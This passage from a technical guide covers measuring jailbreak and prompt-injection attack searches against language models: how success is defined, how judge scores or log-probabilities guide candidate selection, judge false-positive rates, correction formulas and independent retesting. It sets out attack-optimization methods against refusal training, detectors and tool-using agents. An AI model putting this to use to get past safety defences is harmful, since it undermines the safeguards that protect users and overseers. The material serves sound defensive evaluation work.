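Careful labellers can disagree about a reply if they use different definitions of success. Zhu and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it was complete and realistic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) called a reply harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the code it wrote wouldn't run. Zhu and colleagues would probably have counted a reply with broken code as a failure.

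Whether to count partial answers as successes matters even more. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits each request into up to five weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each from 0 to 1. A kettle request might give the shape a weight of 0.5, the material 0.3 and the heating 0.2. A reply that covers the shape perfectly and nothing else scores 0.5, which *JADES* labels a partial success. When the team re-scored five well-known attacks on four models, complete answers made up at most a quarter of the successes for any attack, so excluding partial answers can cut an attack success rate by a factor of four or more.

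For assistants that use tools, an evaluator can define a successful attack by its observable effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the record of the agent's actions shows the intended result. Merely getting the agent to read the malicious text doesn't count.

### Testing how well a score ranks candidates

The trial set should include candidates from early and late rounds, written in more than one way. If no candidate succeeds, the evaluator can't test how well a score ranks them. The evaluator can then switch off part of the defence or use easier requests, but the score that works best under those conditions may not work best against the full defence.

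Here are invented results for five candidates against the chatbot that must not describe kettles. The evaluator sent each one 200 times.

| Candidate | Success rate | Log-probability of the target opening | Mean judge rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 40% | −6.1 | 6.5 |
| K | 20% | −9.0 | 7.0 |
| L | 10% | −5.2 | 4.0 |
| M | 5% | −2.3 | 3.5 |
| N | 1% | −7.4 | 2.0 |

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, Spearman's version is

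ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and *n* is the number of candidates. The judge only swaps J and K, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The log-probability ranks the candidates M, L, J, N, K, which makes Σ*d*² 24 and ρ −0.2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, requires splitting candidates into two groups, here good ones with a success rate of at least 20% and bad ones with a lower rate. The ROC curve plots the share of good candidates accepted against the share of bad ones accepted as the evaluator lowers the cut-off score. The area under it equals the chance that a random good candidate scores above a random bad one, with ties counting as half. Two good and three bad candidates make six pairs of one good and one bad. The judge's scores rank all six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1, while the log-probability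 ranks only one correctly, for 0.17.

The judge has a perfect AUROC even though it rates K above J, which succeeds twice as often. A search that keeps only the top-rated candidate would keep K and discard J, while a search that keeps the top two would keep both. The evaluator should therefore also check which candidates each score would have kept and how often those succeed.

Five candidates are too few for a real trial. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 (about 4%) give a rank correlation of 0.9 or more, so an evaluator who tries several scores will sometimes get such a result by luck. Even with a larger set, the correlation can mislead, because a score may separate hopeless early candidates from decent late ones and still be useless for choosing between two similar prompts, which is what a search mostly has to do. Computing the correlation within each round guards against this. Altenberg's theorem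 suggests also checking whether a candidate's score predicts the success of the variations made from it.

Noise in the success rates also lowers the correlation, even for a perfect score. To see how much, the evaluator can split each candidate's tries in half and correlate the two sets of success rates across candidates. If that correlation is low, the trial needs more tries, which can mean thousands per candidate when successes are rare.

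Schwinn and colleagues ran such a test on real judges, using 6,642 human labels. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Scores from JailJudge and three other judges didn't consistently follow the human ratings from 1 to 5, and averaging the judges' scores didn't help.

The team labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would presumably do better on unfiltered replies. The result alone is therefore not a strong reason to give up on judges. It may still apply to a search that has followed a judge's scores for many rounds, because such a search has also collected replies that a judge rated highly.

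### Noise, cost and access

A cheap, rough score can beat an accurate, expensive one because it lets the search test more candidates. Suppose the candidates' quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 and follows a bell curve, as do the scores. If a score has correlation *r* with quality, the top-scoring of *N* candidates is on average better than a typical candidate by

*r* × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. With a budget of 800 queries, an evaluator who sends each candidate 20 times can test 40 candidates. If the resulting score has a correlation of 0.9, the gain is 0.9 × 2.16 = 1.94. A log-probability takes one query, so the same budget covers 800 candidates, and a correlation of only 0.7 gives 0.7 × 3.17 = 2.22. The log-probability wins as long as its correlation is above about 0.61. In the kettle example its rank correlation was negative,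 and no number of extra candidates can make up for that.

The table suggests scores to try first in the trial. All of them except the one in the fixed-text row depend on how well a second model or a partial measure matches the goal.

| Defence or goal | Score to try first | Access needed | Cost per candidate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model must not write one fixed text | Log-probability of that text | Token probabilities for a chosen string | One call | Repetition that makes the model echo the text, as with StruQ |
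| Refusal training or a protective prompt, internals available | Likelihood of the model's own replies, weighted by a judge | Token probabilities for chosen strings | Several replies and judge calls, plus likelihoods | Judge errors, and too few sampled replies |
| Refusal training or a protective prompt, text only | Judge rating or comparison | Replies | One reply and one or two judge calls | Incomplete replies that get high ratings, order effects |
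| Detector in front of the model | Detector's logit until the candidate passes, then a score for the task | Detector's confidence | One detector call, then one call to the model | Texts that pass because no attack is left in them |
| Tool-using assistant | Software check of each required action, with a judge's comments | Record of tool calls | One full run | Early steps that never lead to the goal |
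| Classifier that returns only a flag | Pass/fail results over many tries or tasks | The flag | Many calls | No difference between most failures |

### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

A score can be accurate on average and still fail in a search. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates and 0.1% of them, a single one, really succeeds. The judge detects 90% of real successes (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and wrongly flags 2% of failures. The expected number of reported successes is

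0.9 × 1 + 0.02 × 999 ≈ 21

and about one of them is real. The judge is right about 98% of the candidates, yet a search that stops at the first reported success will stop at a false one about 96% of the time. If half the candidates had really succeeded, the same judge would have reported 460 successes, 450 of them real. A false-positive rate of 2% is realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured 2.3% for its automated evaluator on 600 replies with human labels.

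Graded scores have the same weakness. Suppose quality again has a standard deviation of 1, and each rating adds an independent error of the same size that averages zero. The top-rated of 10 candidates is overrated by 1.1 on average, and the top-rated of 1,000 by 2.3, because picking the highest rating favours candidates with upward errors as well as good ones. The top-rated candidate's true quality rises by the same amount in this example, so the score still helps, but if no candidate can beat the defence, the search's entire gain in score is error.

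Searches that build on their best candidates make this worse. If a judge overrates any numbered list that mentions kettles, the search will fill up with empty lists, because most variations on an empty list are also empty. Measuring the judge's accuracy on ordinary replies won't reveal the problem, since few ordinary replies are lists of this kind.

Repeating the judge's verdict removes only errors that vary from one verdict to the next. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models, with safety classifiers as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of a single one, lowered the attack success rates by 12 to 24 points. When the judge ran at temperature zero, which makes its verdicts repeatable, the drop disappeared, and the team attributes all of it to randomness in the judge. The ten verdicts therefore show little about how often the attack would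 work again, which takes fresh replies. At temperature zero a judge can also make the same mistake ten times. (The paper describes its test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, so it is hard to say how precise the figures are.)

The ten-out-of-ten rule also rejects real successes. If each verdict on a real success has an independent 90% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct only 35% of the time, whereas the majority would almost always be correct. Neither rule would remove mistakes that depend on the reply's content.

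### What audits of judges have found

Zhu's team checked three common judges against labels the team had assigned to 800 replies. About 10% of attacks on Gemma-2 succeeded, but the judges' estimates were as high as nearly 40%. The errors came from incomplete and unfaithful replies, never from outright refusals. The team suggests that developers built these judges using replies from older models, which mostly either refused or complied. StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three, but the team had chosen its cut-off to suit the same 800 replies.

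Other audits also found that judges overcounted successes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge reported a success rate of 54.9%, while human labellers found 29.7%. The judge caught 97.7% of the real successes, which implies that only about half of the replies it flagged were real successes. The two judges in *Defense-as-Skill* did much better, agreeing with human checks of the agent's actions 94% and 98% of the time, but in every disagreement the judge had reported a false success.

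Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran one safety classifier and three prompted judge models on 596 replies that human annotators had labelled, and found errors in both directions. *Precision* is the share of reported successes that are real. The last column follows from his figures, which imply that about 45% of the replies were really harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
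|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same replies could therefore support a claim that the defence is weak or a claim that it is strong. The three judge models are small, and Gao didn't tune the judges' prompt, so a frontier model would probably miss far fewer successes as a judge.

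In another of his tests, adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful reply made the judge models reverse 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. The added sentence also misled a human annotator in two of 80 cases. Some successful replies in Sabbaghi's attack on the Circuit Breakers model began with a refusal and then complied, so a search using judge models like these could easily have discarded them.

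Automated scanners have a similar problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) used a general language model to regrade replies collected by Garak, a popular open-source scanner. The new grades differed from Garak's on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. A third model served as the reference, after agreeing with one author's labels on 93% of 200 replies. Garak's default evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time, and the general language model 89%.

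The paper's figure of up to ±33% variation in success rates is a worst case. It uses the evaluator's error rate as the margin, which assumes that every error shifts the success rate in the same direction, but false alarms and misses partly cancel out. Replacing the evaluators in the few worst categories raised accuracy to 82% for an extra $0.15 per scan, and replacing all of them cost $5.25.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In Erez's test, a majority vote of three was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

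### Correcting a success rate

Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This correction ignores successes the judge missed, and it works only if success is about as common in the new data as in the audit. His classifier flagged roughly 16% of harmless replies. Its precision is 0.835 when 45% of replies are real successes, but would be about 0.006 in a search where only 0.1% are.

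A standard correction from disease screening uses the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f* instead:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the search with 21 reported successes, the formula gives (0.0209 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) ≈ 0.001, which is correct. If the evaluator had estimated *f* as 2.1% instead of 2%, the result would have been negative. The formula also assumes that *f* is the same for replies that a search has selected, which is often false. When successes are rare, someone has to read the flagged replies, which is quick when there are only 21.

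Even so, every evaluation should report *f*. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) gives false-positive rates as well as recall, because false positives directly inflate the attack success rate.

### An independent final test

The evaluator should stop the search, freeze its best candidates, and retest them with a success check that wasn't used to choose them. A second copy of the judge that guided the search isn't independent. Monteuuis and colleagues found that noise in the judge guiding a Best-of-N search could change the measured success rate by up to 30 points, and they say this noise compounds when the same model also grades the result. If the goal has an observable effect, such as a sent email, software can check for it. Otherwise, a judge from a different model family can sort the replies, and people should read enough of those replies to measure the judge's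 errors.

The replies used to check the result have to be new even if the success test makes no mistakes. Suppose 50 candidates each have a true success rate of 5%, and the evaluator sends each one 20 times. The best of them will show at least three successes (15%) 98% of the time, and at least four (20%) 55% of the time. On 20 new replies, the same candidate would succeed about 5% of the time on average.

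People also need to read some of the replies scored as failures, or missed successes will go unnoticed. For two models that attacks often broke, *AI Security Leaderboard* drew 400 replies for labeling, balanced between reported successes and failures. For two that attacks rarely broke, it drew 100 replies each at random. The labels showed that the evaluator had missed 33% of the real successes in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity.

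A random sample of unflagged replies can miss rare successes. If none of 300 sampled replies is a success, the true share is probably below 1%, but 10,000 unflagged replies could still include nearly 100 successes. Reading the unflagged replies that a different score ranks highest is more likely to find them. The readers shouldn't know which attack or score produced a reply, and two people should label at least part of the sample, since a reply that opens with a refusal can mislead one of them.

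Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. By their counts, 22% of the flagged replies in their dataset were harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). At that precision, one flagged reply is weak evidence that the defence failed. Ten flagged replies would include at least one harmful one 92% of the time if the judge's errors were independent, though errors on the same request probably aren't. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after it. Judge errors affect Hughes's own figures less because his team read every flagged reply.

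### Comparing scores on equal budgets

A fair comparison of two scores keeps everything else the same: the starting prompts, the program that writes new candidates, the final test and the budget. Running both searches for the same number of rounds isn't enough to match their budgets, because one round may take a single call and another 500. The comparison should also include a search that chooses candidates at random.

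Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four attacks on a common scale, the number of arithmetic operations used. They measured progress at many budgets and fitted the curve

*S*(*B*) = *a* + *b*(1 − e^(−*cB*))

where *B* is the budget, *a* the starting level, *a* + *b* the ceiling and *c* the speed of approach. An attack gets half of its possible improvement by *B* = ln 2 / *c*. The paper calls *S* an attack success rate, but it is the average rating from a GPT-5 judge. The table gives the fitted values for three of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The judge rated harm from 1 to 10 and relevance to the request from 0 to 10.

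| Attack | Harm rating, start | Harm rating, ceiling | Relevance, start | Relevance, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9.11 | 9.80 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| Best-of-N | 3.79 | 8.83 | 2.39 | 5.38 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 3.19 | 5.16 | 0.92 | 1.46 |

PAIR has the higher harm rating at every compute budget, but it leads on relevance only at small budgets. The fitted relevance curves cross at about 1,000 trillion operations. An evaluator who tested one budget with one rating could therefore find either attack stronger, depending on which they chose. PAIR's harm rating also starts within 0.7 points of its ceiling, so most of it comes from how PAIR writes prompts rather than from the search that follows.

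The study compares whole attacks, but one experiment provides some evidence about the score. Wang and colleagues told PAIR's attacking model to aim for the same target string as Greedy Coordinate Gradient. PAIR's ceiling for harm fell from 9.80 to 8.60, still far above Greedy Coordinate Gradient's 5.16. This suggests that how an attack writes candidates mattered more here than its goal.

Their cost formula includes the defended model and the attacking model but leaves out the judge. That would be a serious omission in a comparison of scores, because a judge's rating can take as much computing as the reply it rates. An evaluator should report both the total computing, which determines what the attack costs, and the number of calls to the defended model, which determines how easily the company could notice the attack.

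### What a failed search shows

If a search fails on all 50 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 6% for cases of the same kind. That limit applies only to the tested combination of score, candidate writer, starting prompts and budget, so other attacks could succeed more often against the same defence.

The search log often helps explain the failure. If the score never rose, the search had no guidance, or its candidates were too poor for any score to help. If the score rose but the attack still failed, the search was probably using the wrong score, as in Zhu's attacks with the usual openings. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the search was too short. The evaluator should also run the same search against the model with the defence removed. If that search fails too, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the defence from the original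 failure.

A score that works against one defence may fail against another, so an evaluator should try several before calling a defence robust. Circuit Breakers and GPT-4.1 mini both looked much safer in tests that used only the likelihood of an agreeing opening as the score. A sensible minimum is a likelihood score where access allows it, a score based on a judge's reading of the replies, and a plain random search.

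The evaluator should count a test case as broken if any of these searches breaks it and the independent test confirms the success. That test matters more with three searches, because the judges have three times as many chances to report a false success. Three searches also use three times the budget, so to find out whether the variety of scores helped, the evaluator should compare them with a single search given the same total budget.
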